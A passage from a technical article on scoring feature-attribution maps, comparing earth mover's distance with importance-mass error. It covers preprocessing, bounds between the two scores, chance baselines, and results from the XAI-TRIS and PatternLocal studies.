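| None | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

Without a threshold, the map with the bright error is clearly better. With a threshold of 0.5 it is worse, and with 0.9 it has the worst possible score. Reporting only one row would mislead readers about at least one of these maps.

### A rule for preparing maps

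The main scores should use the map with as little processing as possible, and everyone involved should agree on the steps before seeing any results:

1. Merge colour channels by adding their absolute values, using the same rule for every method.
2. Take absolute values before shrinking or smoothing a map. Otherwise neighbouring values of opposite sign cancel.
3. Divide by the total. Do not subtract the minimum, square the values or apply a threshold.

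A study may have good reason to depart from these steps. For instance, a study of evidence for one class might keep only positive values. It should then report the scores with absolute values next to the positive-only scores, so that readers can see how much the choice matters. A method whose definition includes squaring or a cut-off can keep that step, but a comparison should list it as part of the method.

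The write-up should state the order of the steps, the resolution at which each method works and, if it reports precision, the rule for breaking ties. For superpixel methods, it also helps to report the lowest IME that any map could reach with the same patches. This minimum is 1 minus the largest fraction of any one patch that lies inside the mask. In the 3×3 example it is 0.56, so a score of 0.60 would be close to the best possible.

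A curve over thresholds is worth adding when users will see only the strongest part of a map, or when the methods differ as much in resolution as they do in the lesion test. Ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9 of the peak are enough to show where the ranking changes. Both scores should appear at each threshold, with the average number of pixels that remain. If the pixel counts differ widely between methods, a second curve can keep the same number of pixels for every method, such as the top 1%, 5% and 10%.

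Precision corresponds to one point on this second kind of curve. Keeping the k highest pixels, where k is the size of the mask, and setting them all to 1 makes IME equal to 1 minus precision. A study that needs a single threshold should choose it on separate validation images, because picking the best point on the test curve would tune the threshold to the test images.

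## Where the two scores disagree: shifted, partial and scattered maps

EMD and IME can rank two maps in opposite order, even when everyone prepares the maps the same way. IME measures only how much importance lies outside the mask, while EMD also depends on how far away that importance lies and how evenly the map covers the mask. The table gives both scores for four situations on the example grid: a shifted map, a stray pixel, a halo around the object, and a mask with two separate objects.

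| Map | IME | EMD |
|---|---|---|
| Right shape, 1 pixel too far right | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Right shape, 2 pixels too far right | 1 | 0.20 |
| Right shape, 5 pixels too far right | 1 | 0.51 |
| 80% on the block, 20% on row 1, column 3 | 0.20 | 0.034 |
| 80% on the block, 20% on row 8, column 8 | 0.20 | 0.186 |
| Halo on the five pixels that border the block | 1 | 0.145 |
| Two relevant blocks, map marks one exactly | 0 | 0.43 |
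| Two relevant blocks, map marks a 2×2 blob midway between them | 1 | 0.39 |
| Two relevant blocks, uniform map | 0.875 | at most 0.30 |

In the last three rows, the mask has a second relevant block in rows 7–8, columns 7–8.

### Shifts, stray pixels and halos

The EMD of a shifted copy is the length of the shift divided by δmax, so it grows steadily with the shift. IME depends on the map's overlap with the mask. Here the overlap ends after a shift of two pixels, and IME stays at 1 for any larger shift.

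IME reaches 1 after a smaller shift when the object is narrower. If a bar is w pixels wide and the map moves sideways by t pixels, IME is t/w until it reaches 1. A 2-pixel shift gives an IME of 0.25 for a bar 8 pixels wide and an IME of 1 for a line 1 pixel wide. On a 64×64 image, EMD is 0.022 in both cases. Comparing IME between thick and thin objects can therefore mislead if the attribution method tends to be off by a pixel or two.

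A stray pixel that holds 20% of the mass gives an IME of 0.2 wherever it lies, but the EMD rises with its average distance from the four pixels of the block. The EMD is 0.2 times that average distance, divided by δmax. The average distance is 1.66 pixels from row 1, column 3, and 9.21 pixels from the far corner, so the EMD is more than five times as high in the far corner.

The two scores rank the far stray pixel and the 1-pixel shift in opposite order. IME is lower for the stray pixel (0.20 against 0.50), while EMD is lower for the shift (0.10 against 0.186). EMD is higher for the stray pixel than for the shift once the stray pixel holds more than about 11% of the mass. The more useful ranking depends on the map's purpose. The shifted map is good enough for a user who wants to find the object, whereas the stray pixel might suggest a second object in the opposite corner. The map with the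 stray pixel is better for a user who wants to know exactly which pixels carry information.

The halo is a more extreme case because none of its importance is on a relevant pixel, yet its EMD is lower than that of the map with 80% of its mass in the right place and 20% in the far corner. Clark and colleagues describe such halos just outside the tetrominoes in many maps for CORR images, in which smoothed noise makes the surrounding pixels useful as suppressors. They saw the halos with both a linear model and a multi-layer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers.

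### A limit that works in one direction

The two scores are not completely independent. When distances are in pixels, the transport cost can never be smaller than IME:

OT ≥ IME

To prove this, take the cheapest transport plan and look only at the mass that starts outside the mask. All of it has to end up on relevant pixels, and the centres of two different pixels are at least 1 apart. Therefore:

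OT = sum of γ_ij · d_ij over all i and j

≥ sum of γ_ij · d_ij over all i outside F+ and all j

≥ sum of γ_ij over all i outside F+ and all j

= sum of p_i over all i outside F+

= IME

The first inequality drops the moves that start inside the mask, whose contribution can't be negative. The second replaces each remaining distance with 1. Dividing by δmax gives EMD ≥ IME/δmax.

The two scores can be equal. Suppose a map puts a quarter of its mass on each of three pixels in the block, but puts the last quarter in row 1, column 3, instead of row 1, column 2. That quarter has to move one pixel, so OT and IME are both 0.25.

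The limit is weak on large images. With 64×64 pixels, an IME of 1 only guarantees an EMD of at least 0.011. The limit is still useful for testing scoring code, because an OT below the IME points to a mistake, such as using different masks for the two scores or measuring distances in downsampled cells.

A sharper version says more about the map. Let D be the average distance from the misplaced mass to the nearest relevant pixel. The same argument, with the actual distances in place of 1, gives OT ≥ IME · D, or:

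D ≤ OT / IME

The limit OT/IME is 9.2 pixels for the far stray pixel, where the true value of D is 8.5, and 2 pixels for the 1-pixel shift, where the true value is 1. The limit also works for published averages. In the lesion test of Gjølbye and colleagues, PatternLocal's thresholded maps have an EMD of 0.102 and an IME of 0.827, so the misplaced importance lies on average no more than about 22 pixels from the nearest lesion. The limit is loose if a map leaves out whole regions, because filling them raises OT without affecting IME.

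There is no corresponding limit in the other direction, so a map with an IME of 0 can have a high EMD if the relevant pixels are far apart. Suppose the mask consists of the single pixel in row 1, column 1, and the 2×2 block in the lower right corner. A map with all its mass on the single pixel has an IME of 0, but its EMD is 0.74 because 80% of the mass has to move across the grid to the block. Only how far apart the relevant pixels are limits the EMD of such a map. If the mask is one 2×2 block, the EMD can't exceed 0.086.

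### Two relevant regions

If both corner blocks are relevant and a map marks only the upper one, half of the map's mass has to move to the lower one. The centres of the blocks are 6√2 pixels apart, so OT is 3√2 and EMD is 3√2 / 7√2 = 3/7, or about 0.43.

A uniform map contains no information about the image, but it has a lower EMD. One transport plan sends each pixel's mass to the nearer block and splits the mass of pixels equally far from both. The average distance to the centre of the nearer block is 3.21 pixels, and spreading the mass evenly within the blocks adds at most 0.71 pixels, the distance from a block's centre to each of its pixels. OT is therefore at most 3.92 and EMD at most 0.40. A better plan, which sends more of the mass to the near side of each block, moves the mass about 2.9 pixels on average and lowers the upper bound on EMD to 0.30. The blob in the middle of the grid,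 which touches neither block, has an EMD of 0.39.

EMD is thus highest for the only one of the three maps with all its importance on relevant pixels. That map has the best IME, at 0, compared with 0.875 for the uniform map and 1 for the blob. The uniform map is better than the blob on both scores, but the ranking of every other pair depends on which score is used.

#### The masks in LIN and XOR

The masks for the LIN, MULT and XOR scenarios of XAI-TRIS also have two regions, because they include both the T and the L. These shapes are larger than the blocks on the example grid and closer together relative to the image. The mass of a map that highlights only one shape therefore has a shorter distance to move, but a map that covers the whole image also benefits, because more of its mass is already on or near a relevant pixel.

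Suppose a map spreads a share a of its mass evenly over the T and the rest evenly over the L, and the centres of the shapes are d pixels apart. Then, roughly:

EMD ≈ |a − 0.5| · d / δmax

In the earlier example with the shapes 40 pixels apart, moving 10% of the mass from the T to the L lowers EMD from 0.22 to 0.18. IME is 0 either way, so the EMD measures only how evenly the map divides its importance between the shapes.

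Clark and colleagues report an average score for random maps that corresponds to an EMD of about 0.125 in the scenarios other than RIGID. By the formula, a perfect map of the T alone would score better than this only if the two shapes were less than 22 pixels apart. They are very likely farther apart, since each is up to 24 pixels long and they lie towards opposite corners. If the distance were 40 pixels, a map of the T would need at least 22% of its mass on the other shape to score better than a random map.

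Whether this penalty is fair depends on the scenario. In LIN, a model can classify every image by checking only whether the T is present. A map that marks only the T's position would describe that model correctly, so IME is the more sensible score here. In XOR, an accurate model has to use both shapes, so a map that shows only one leaves out something essential, which EMD penalizes but IME does not.

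### Does EMD go easy on omissions?

The transport cost in EMD is symmetric, as Bylinskii and colleagues note. Exchanging the map and the mask reverses every move but leaves its length unchanged. Clark and colleagues, however, write that their EMD score de-emphasizes omissions of relevant pixels and emphasizes false positives.

When two blocks are relevant and the map marks only one, EMD is 0.43. EMD is also 0.43 when only one block is relevant and the map marks both evenly. IME distinguishes the omission in the first map, which scores 0, from the false positive in the second, which scores 0.5.

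EMD also penalizes small errors lightly when they are close to correct pixels. If the map leaves out one of the block's four pixels and covers the other three evenly, EMD is 0.029. If it covers all four and adds the pixel in row 1, column 3, at equal brightness, EMD is 0.034.

When Bylinskii and colleagues deleted pixels at random, EMD again penalized gaps only lightly if surviving pixels were nearby. They add that EMD heavily penalizes omissions far from any predicted importance.

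#### The subset and the outline

Clark and colleagues support their claim with artificial maps for the 8×8 images, where marking part of the shape gave a better EMD than marking its outline. The tetrominoes in these images are only one pixel thick, so any outline that differs from the shape must lie outside it. The comparison is therefore between a map that misses some relevant pixels and one that marks irrelevant pixels.

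However, the result depends on the subset. For a T made of a horizontal bar of three pixels with one pixel below the middle, an outline map that spreads its mass evenly over the eight pixels sharing an edge with the T has an EMD of 0.106. A map with all its mass on the middle pixel of the bar scores better than the outline, at 0.076, while one with all its mass on an end pixel of the bar scores slightly worse, at 0.111.

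For a mask with two shapes, the order can reverse much more clearly. If the T and the L are five pixels apart on the 8×8 grid, a perfect map of the T alone has an EMD of about 0.25. An outline of both shapes has an EMD of about 0.11, although it marks no relevant pixels. The claim about omissions fairly describes small gaps within one compact shape, but it fails when a map misses one of two shapes.

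Clark and colleagues describe EMD more precisely in EXACT, the web platform for scoring attribution methods. They explain that a perfect score means the map "perfectly and evenly covers" the relevant pixels, but they also repeat the claim that the score de-emphasizes omissions.

#### A consequence for the whitening study

The same tension appears in Clark and colleagues' more recent study of whitening, which removes correlations from the data before training. They define a correct explanation as one that highlights any subset of the tetromino pixels and nothing outside them. But they score maps with precision and EMD, which both penalize subsets, so a map of half the tetromino pixels is correct by their definition but doesn't get a perfect score on either measure.

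They find that the same three whitening methods do best on both scores, and they attribute the gain to weaker suppressors. They may well be right, since the heat maps also look more concentrated on the shapes. However, a map can improve on both scores by covering the tetrominoes more completely, even if the share of importance outside them stays the same. Agreement between precision and EMD cannot rule this out, because both depend on coverage. IME would have isolated the change in false attribution.

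### Eight scores for predicting human gaze

Bylinskii and colleagues offer the broadest comparison of EMD with other scores, although they studied where people look in photographs. They used 300 photographs, each viewed for two seconds by 39 people, and turned the recorded gaze positions into a map for each photograph. They then examined eight scores for comparing predicted maps with these gaze maps.

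Two predictions for one photograph illustrate how EMD penalizes false positives by distance. The first is sparse and overlaps less with the true map than the second does, but its mass is closer to where people looked. It therefore scores better on EMD and worse on a metric that measures only overlap.

To see how the choice of score affects rankings, they scored several simple predictions. The table shows four of these predictions and their results on four of the eight scores, averaged over the photographs. Overlap is calculated by taking the smaller of the two maps' values at each pixel and adding these up over all pixels.

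| Prediction | EMD, unscaled (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) | Overlap (higher is better) | Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze of one other viewer | 3.48 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 6.19 |
| Blob at the image centre | 3.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Gaze map of a different photograph | 4.59 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 6.12 |
| Uniform map | 6.35 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.09 |

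A map of one other viewer's gaze ranks first on EMD and correlation, second on overlap and last on Kullback–Leibler divergence. The map is sparse, and the divergence becomes very large wherever the prediction is near zero but people did look. EMD can fill such gaps by moving mass from nearby.

The central blob scores almost as well on EMD as the other viewer's gaze, although it is the same for every photograph. People tend to look near the middle, and mass there is never very far from anywhere else. The gap between the blob and the other viewer's gaze is much wider on correlation.

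#### Similar rankings do not make the scores interchangeable

Bylinskii and colleagues also ranked the actual prediction models on their benchmark with each score. EMD, correlation, overlap and two scores based on individual gaze points gave similar rankings, with pairwise rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. They suggest two reasons why EMD agreed with scores that ignore distance. All of these scores reward predictions near the centre of the image, and the models of the time mostly missed completely, such as by highlighting the wrong object, and rarely placed the highlight slightly off the right one. They expect that the agreement could change if models improve.

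The second reason probably applies to importance maps too. EMD and IME will rank attribution methods alike if the methods differ mainly in how much importance they scatter over the whole image, but the rankings can differ if the methods vary in how closely the importance surrounds the object or in how many objects they cover.

In XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues report that their mass-based score mostly agrees with EMD. In one exception, PatternAttribution, a method that tries to separate signal from noise at each neuron, is clearly the best on the mass-based score for LIN images with white noise, but not on EMD. This holds for both the linear model and the multi-layer perceptron. Suppressors can't explain the difference, because white noise contains none. One possible cause is how importance is divided between the T and the L, which affects EMD but not IME.

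EMD also does not match how people judge maps by eye very well. Bylinskii and colleagues discuss an experiment by other researchers in which people chose which of two maps looked closer to the true one. The ranking based on these choices was closest to those from correlation, overlap and one of the scores based on gaze points, and furthest from those from EMD and Kullback–Leibler divergence. People seem to pay most attention to the brightest spots, how compact they are and whether there are the right number of them.

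### When to forgive an offset

Bylinskii and colleagues suggest EMD when some error in location is acceptable. A synthetic mask, unlike gaze data, has no measurement error, so the reason for tolerating location errors must come from the map or how it is used.

Limited resolution is one good reason for a map to place importance just outside the relevant features. A method that works on superpixels, or that enlarges a coarse map from inside a network, cannot follow an object's border exactly. Blurring has a similar effect. Suppose the relevant pixels form a long horizontal line, and a map spreads its importance evenly over that line and the rows directly above and below it. IME is 0.67, which looks poor, but the misplaced mass only has to move one pixel, so on a 64×64 image the EMD is less than 0.01. Someone using the map to find the line would hardly notice the error.

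A sensible test is to compare OT/IME with the map's resolution. If the ratio is smaller than a typical patch width, the misplaced importance lies on average within one patch width of the object, and coarse resolution may explain it. If the ratio is many times larger, coarse resolution does not fully explain it, and the cause could be either distant false positives or missing regions.

An offset should be penalised in full when the neighbouring pixels mean something different. Gjølbye and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a recording of noise from an unaffected region to improve its accuracy. Suppose the two regions have the same shape and size, lie side by side with centres 10 pixels apart on a 128×128 scan, and each receive half of the importance. EMD is then only 0.028, while IME is 0.5. A clinician who took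 both regions to be affected would be badly misled, even though the regions are close together.

The CORR images in XAI-TRIS raise the same problem, because their most useful suppressors lie just outside the shapes. Suppose half of a map's importance covers the shape and the other half forms a halo six pixels away on average. IME is 0.5, but EMD can be as low as 0.034. EMD therefore penalizes false attribution least where the benchmark was designed to provoke it. IME is the better score for ranking methods by how well they avoid suppressors. EMD is still useful for diagnosis, because a halo produces a high IME together with a low EMD.

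It is possible to build the distinction into the transport cost itself. If every unit of mass that enters the mask from outside pays a fixed charge of c pixels on top of its distance, the total cost becomes:

OT + c · IME

The mass that has to enter always equals IME, so the charge c doesn't change the optimal transport plan. With c = 0 the score is the ordinary earth mover's distance, and with a very large c the ranking follows IME except where two maps tie on it. Choosing c means deciding how many pixels of distance are as bad as marking the wrong structure. On the example grid, the far stray pixel scores 1.84 + 0.2c and the 1-pixel shift scores 1 + 0.5c, so the shift is the worse error only if c is above 2.8.

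## Comparing with random maps and edge filters

An IME of 0.80 means that 20% of a map's importance lies on relevant pixels. Whether that is a good result depends on how much importance would land there by chance. A null map, which is a map made without the model, supplies this reference point. The simplest one is uniform. It puts equal importance on each of the image's D pixels, so its mass inside the mask equals the mask's share of the image:

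IME of a uniform map = 1 − |F+| / D

A random map has the same IME on average, because every pixel is equally likely to receive any given value. The table shows the formula's results for the 4,096-pixel images of XAI-TRIS.

| Mask | Relevant pixels | Chance level of IME | An IME of 0.80 as a share of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN, MULT, XOR, without blurred edges | 512 | 0.875 | 91% |
| RIGID, without blurred edges | 64 | 0.984 | 81% |
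| LIN, MULT, XOR, with blurred edges | about 860 | 0.79 | 101% |
| RIGID, with blurred edges | about 160 | 0.96 | 83% |

The benchmark's masks include the blurred edges, so an IME of 0.80 is no better than chance in three of the scenarios but modestly better than chance in RIGID.

The formula can mislead if the scoring code also thresholds or resizes the maps. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) instead measures the chance level by running random maps through the same code. The paper studies models that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. It scores maps by the share of the highlighted region that lies inside an expert's outline of the left ventricle. Random maps with the same support and threshold scored 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles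 fill less of the image. Anyone comparing the two groups' raw scores could mistake this gap for a difference between models.

### The narrow range of EMD

EMD can range from 0 to 1, but random maps score well below 1. In the journal version of XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues report averages for random maps that convert to an EMD of about 0.30 in the RIGID scenario and 0.125 in the others. On a 64×64 image, these values correspond to moving importance an average of about 27 and 11 pixels.

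The range of EMD scores is narrow because EMD divides by the distance between opposite corners, and almost no mass has to move that far. When two large shapes lie towards opposite corners, every pixel is fairly close to one of them. An EMD of 0.06 then looks nearly perfect, although it is about half the chance level. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow range makes it hard to tell methods apart.

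There is no simple formula for the EMD of a uniform map, because it depends on where the relevant pixels are. On the example grid, the uniform map has an EMD of 0.47 when the 2×2 block is in its usual corner and 0.24 when the block is in the middle. The IME is 0.94 in both cases. In LIN, MULT and XOR the mask never changes, so one run of the solver gives the chance level for the whole dataset. In RIGID the shape moves, so each image has its own chance level.

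### Dividing by the null score

Suppose a map mixes the truth, with weight 1 − λ, and a uniform haze, with weight λ. By the mixing property of transport costs, its EMD is λ times that of the uniform map. The same holds for IME, because only the haze puts mass outside the mask. Therefore:

IME / (IME of the uniform map) = EMD / (EMD of the uniform map) = λ

The hazy map from the section on preparation, with 1 on the block and 0.1 elsewhere, has an IME of 0.60 and an EMD of 0.30. Dividing these by 0.94 and 0.47, respectively, gives 0.64 in both cases. Both scores reflect the same defect, an even haze over all 64 pixels that makes up 0.64 of the map's mass.

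For IME, this division is the standard correction for chance in another form. Han and Kim point to the adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement between groupings, which subtracts the score expected by chance and rescales the rest. Applied to IMA, this gives:

(IMA − chance IMA) / (1 − chance IMA) = 1 − IME / (chance IME)

A different correction divides IMA by its chance level. Clark and colleagues do this in their watermark study and call the result relative importance on watermarks (RIW). An RIW of 1 is chance, and 2 means that pixels in the region receive twice the average importance. RIW is easy to interpret, but its maximum depends on the size of the region. For the masks without blurred edges, a perfect map would score 8 in LIN and 64 in RIGID, so RIW values are not comparable between the two.

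#### What division leaves unchanged

On a single image, every method's score is divided by the same number, so the ranking of the methods doesn't change. The gaps between methods look larger, but so does the variation within each method. Division mainly helps when comparing datasets whose masks differ in size or position.

Comparing with chance also doesn't make the two scores agree on errors other than an even haze. The halo around the block has an IME of 1.07 times chance but an EMD of only 0.31 times. A map that marks only one of two relevant corner blocks still scores worse than chance, with an EMD at least 1.4 times as high.

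If the chance level varies between images, the result also depends on whether scores are divided by it before or after averaging. Dividing each image's score by its own chance level and then averaging gives every image the same weight, while dividing the average score by the average chance level gives more weight to images with a high chance level, such as those with a shape near a corner.

A score well above chance doesn't show that the model uses the region. To test whether it does, Han and Kim replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, and as a control replaced an equal area outside it. For one convolutional network, the overlap was higher in children (4.71 times chance) than in adults (4.20 times chance), but replacing the ventricle moved the prediction 3.4 times as much as the control did in children, compared with 6.0 times as much in adults.

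### Dividing by the null's spread

Clark and colleagues propose widening the range of EMD in future work by subtracting the average score of the null maps, or by subtracting it and then dividing by the standard deviation of the null scores. The second method gives a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a map's score and the null average.

Z-scores are useful for ruling out luck, but they are a poor measure of quality. With random maps whose absolute values are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and masks without blurred edges, the IME has a standard deviation of about 0.003 in LIN and 0.001 in RIGID, because random values average out over thousands of pixels. An IME of 0.80 is then 25 standard deviations better than chance in LIN and about 165 in RIGID, although it is 91% of the chance level in LIN and 81% in RIGID. Doubling the image's height and width, with everything in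 proportion, would double both z-scores without improving the map.

The z-score also depends on how the random maps are generated. A null map that puts all its mass on one random pixel has the same average IME in LIN, 0.875, but a standard deviation of 0.33. Against this null, an IME of 0.80 is only 0.2 standard deviations better than chance. Real importance maps are usually somewhere between these extremes, since nearby pixels tend to have similar values. A study that reports z-scores therefore has to describe how smooth its random maps are. Dividing the IME by the null average avoids most of this problem and seems the better default.

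#### A parallel from political science

Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, makes a related case for null baselines. Political scientists use EMD to compare groups, for example the left–right positions of 500 citizens and 50 representatives. Even if both groups come from the same population, they will differ a little by chance. EMD can't be negative, so these differences make the measured distance greater than zero on average. Hung proposes using random permutations to estimate how large the distance would be if both groups came from the same population.

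Hung also warns that the usual bootstrap interval, which comes from resampling the observed data, cannot replace this baseline. The warning applies to importance maps too, because a tight interval around a method's average EMD does not show whether the method beats a random map. The correction applies less directly. Hung's null is two identical populations and marks the low end of the scale, whereas the null for an importance map is a map unrelated to the mask. A perfect map still scores exactly 0, so there is no upward bias to subtract.

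### Nulls that are harder to beat

A uniform map is a weak baseline for EMD if relevant features tend to lie near the middle. In RIGID, the generator places the shape at random but keeps it entirely inside the image. If a map put all its mass on the central pixel, that mass would have to move about 21 pixels on average, giving an EMD of roughly 0.24. This is better than the 0.30 of random maps, even though the map uses neither the model nor the image. Its IME would be close to chance, since the central pixel is rarely part of the shape.

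The same effect explains the central blob's good EMD in the gaze comparison by Bylinskii and colleagues. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) reports a case in which a centred blob scored better on EMD than a model of visual attention, and proposes a "shuffled" version of the score to remove the bias towards the centre.

Other null maps, such as edge filters, use the image but not the model. An edge filter highlights places where brightness changes abruptly, so it will find a relevant object with sharp borders whether or not any model does. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) includes both a random map and an edge map in a test on 200 locally edited images, with the edited area as the mask. The random map scored 0.170 and the edge map 0.380 on average precision, which depends on how the pixels rank and where higher is better. But in a separate test of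 whether the highlighted pixels affect the detector's output, the edge map had no clear advantage over the random one.

Twelve of the seventeen maps in that study beat the random map at locating the edits, but the result changed with a different detector. A claim that a method beats chance is therefore specific to the model as well as the dataset.

### The XAI-TRIS experiment

Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with four baselines that ignore the model:

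- the Sobel filter, which approximates how steeply brightness changes
- the Laplace filter, which approximates how abruptly that steepness changes
- random values drawn evenly between −1 and 1
- the absolute values of the input image itself

They trained three kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with four fully connected layers, and a convolutional neural network (CNN) with four convolutional blocks. Logistic regression can only solve the LIN scenario, so the four scenarios and three backgrounds give 27 combinations of dataset and architecture. Some combinations lack results for some methods because, for example, Guided Grad-CAM works only on CNNs.

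For each dataset, they tried 20 values of the signal strength α to find one that met their 80% accuracy threshold. The table shows the chosen values of α, with the accuracies for the two noise backgrounds.

| Scenario | α: WHITE | α: CORR | α: IMAGENET | Accuracy of MLP / CNN, WHITE | Accuracy of MLP / CNN, CORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 87.9% / 90.1% | 100% / 99.9% |
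| MULT | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 85.8% / 100% | 89.2% / 98.5% |
| RIGID | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.6 | 88.9% / 100% | 99.5% / 100% |
| XOR | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.9% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

#### No method is best

Within most combinations, the attribution methods scored similarly, and no method was best in every combination. Mass accuracy was often 0.5 or less, meaning that at least half of the importance was on irrelevant pixels. The exceptions were all for CNNs in RIGID, where LRP averaged above 0.8 with white noise and with photographs, and Integrated Gradients and the gradient-based SHAP method did so with white noise. Their IME was therefore below 0.2, compared with about 0.96 expected by chance.

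LIME failed in every scenario at 64×64 pixels but did better on the 8×8 images. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well in LIN, as Clark and colleagues had expected from earlier work. Both methods also did well in XOR, where both shapes appear in every image at fixed positions, but did worse when the shapes moved.

With correlated noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in RIGID and XOR. Clark and colleagues conclude that a method should outperform such baselines to justify its use in practice.

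#### Correlated backgrounds

Scores got worse and more variable from WHITE to CORR in most cases, most clearly for mass accuracy in RIGID. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors. The halos around the shapes and the models' accuracies both support their explanation. In LIN, for example, the models reached about 100% accuracy with correlated noise despite a weaker signal, as expected if they used neighbouring pixels to cancel the noise.

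However, α is also lower for CORR than for WHITE in three scenarios, so the shapes are fainter relative to the noise. Fainter shapes could reduce the scores even without suppressors. XOR is the cleanest comparison because α is 0.1 for both backgrounds and every model is at least 99.9% accurate.

#### Architectures

In LIN, the three architectures had similar scores. The CNN did better than the MLP in RIGID, while the MLP did relatively well in MULT and XOR, where the shapes stay in place. Clark and colleagues warn that models with similar accuracy can have maps that differ greatly in quality, though users may expect the maps to be similarly good.

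Part of the CNN's lead in RIGID may come from better learning, since with white noise its accuracy was 100% and the MLP's was 88.9%. The results with correlated noise are better evidence that architecture itself matters, because the CNN still led, especially on mass accuracy for a few of the methods, even though the two models' accuracies were nearly equal.

### Why the shapes in RIGID are so easy to see

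Clark and colleagues advise treating the RIGID results with caution because the models needed a strong signal to reach 80% accuracy. That signal made the tetrominoes stand out far more than objects in realistic images usually do. They suggest that a future study could instead fix the signal strength for all scenarios.

The generator equalizes the overall magnitude of shapes and backgrounds, so a small shape gets higher pixel values than a large one. RIGID has the smallest shapes and, among the CORR datasets, by far the highest α. With the generator's settings, the middle of a shape in RIGID's CORR images differs from the background by about six standard deviations of the noise, compared with about 0.4 in XOR and 0.1 in LIN.

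This also explains much of the Laplace filter's success. In its usual form, the filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. In smoothed noise, neighbouring values are almost equal, so the result is close to zero, with a standard deviation about 1.4% of the original noise's. At the edge of a shape, the filter's response is at least 10% of the shape's height. The edge response is around fifty times the noise response in RIGID and about three times in XOR, but no stronger than the noise response in LIN. But the filter makes white noise about 4.5 times stronger, which hides even the edges in RIGID.

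When an edge filter scores better than a feature-importance method, the method has failed to find something that a few arithmetic operations could find. That counts against the method if its purpose is to locate relevant features. But it doesn't show that the method's map describes the model badly, because the filter scores well without describing any model. Gjølbye and colleagues likewise attribute the filters' strong results in RIGID to the shapes' sharp lines.

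#### When a good score comes from visibility

An attribution method might also score well for the same reason as the filter. In their watermark study, Clark and colleagues found an average RIW of about 2 for watermarked test images and about 1 for the same images without the watermark. The watermark covers 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 means it received about 24% of the importance. The raw image and the Laplace filter gave similar results.

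The presence of a watermark in a test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the attribution method, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The methods therefore responded mostly to how the image looked and only slightly to what the model had learned.

Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and the models were about as accurate as before. But with the gradient-based SHAP method and one variant of LRP, the watermark now reduced the area's importance instead of raising it. Edges alone cannot explain this, because the absolute response of the Laplace filter is the same under both scales. These methods seem to depend heavily on the numerical values of the pixels.

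The study used one type of CNN with default settings and did not control the information in the cats and dogs. Even so, it weakens the case for benchmarks with conspicuous targets, including artificial brain lesions. Clark and colleagues warn that such targets may inflate scores, and they call for benchmarks in which the relevant features blend into the background.

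## Running and reporting a fair comparison of methods

Anyone comparing attribution methods has to choose settings for most of them, and a poor choice can make a good method look bad. LIME, for instance, needs a bandwidth, which controls how strongly it favours perturbed images close to the original. The PatternLocal study by Gjølbye and colleagues is a useful example because they searched systematically for good settings and reported both EMD and IME.

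### How PatternLocal removes suppressors

PatternLocal starts with a local surrogate, a linear model that imitates the real model near one input. LIME produces such a surrogate, and a gradient can also serve as one. Since a suppressor can have a large weight in such a model, PatternLocal replaces each weight with a covariance:

surrogate output = sum of w_i · x_i over all i

importance of feature i = covariance(x_i, surrogate output) / variance(surrogate output)

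It estimates both quantities from training images and gives more weight to images near the one it explains. In the two-sensor example, x2 then gets an importance of 0.

Gjølbye and colleagues also work through a non-linear problem, in which three features contain two signals and a shared noise d:

x1 = s1 + d

x2 = s2 − d

x3 = d

The class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign, as in XOR. Since (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3) equals s1·s2, a model can solve the task by using x3 to cancel the noise. The gradient of this product is (s2, s1, s1 − s2). For s1 = 1 and s2 = −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so half of the absolute importance falls on the suppressor x3 and IME is 0.5. The surrogate output is −x1 + x2 + 2·x3 = s2 − s1, which contains no noise. If both signals have a variance of 1, PatternLocal returns (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and IME falls to 0.

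This derivation uses the covariances of the whole population, but PatternLocal favours nearby images, which can bring part of the suppressor back. Suppose signal and noise in the two-sensor example are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the weight of a training case falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve of width h. Then:

IME = 1 / (h² + 2)

With a very small h, IME is 0.5, the same as for the surrogate's own weights of 1 and −1. It falls to 0.33 for h = 1 and 0.09 for h = 3. How well PatternLocal removes suppressors therefore depends on its bandwidth.

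Gjølbye and colleagues say the main limitation is the need for representative training data near each input. They also expect problems when objects do not line up from one image to the next, as in ordinary photographs. The covariance idea comes from work on linear models, and *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models* also extends it to generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature.

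### The design of the PatternLocal study

Gjølbye and colleagues used the LIN, XOR and RIGID scenarios of XAI-TRIS with white and correlated noise. They set aside 2,000 images in each dataset for validation and 2,000 for testing. They trained an MLP and a CNN and required a test accuracy above 90%, compared with 80% in the original benchmark.

For each dataset, they varied the signal strength α from 0.1 to 0.9 and retuned the methods at each value. Each tuning run had 200 trials. Each trial tested one combination of settings on the validation images, and an optimizer used the earlier results to pick the next combination. They selected the combination with the lowest average EMD against the true masks. Improvement levelled off after about 100 to 150 trials.

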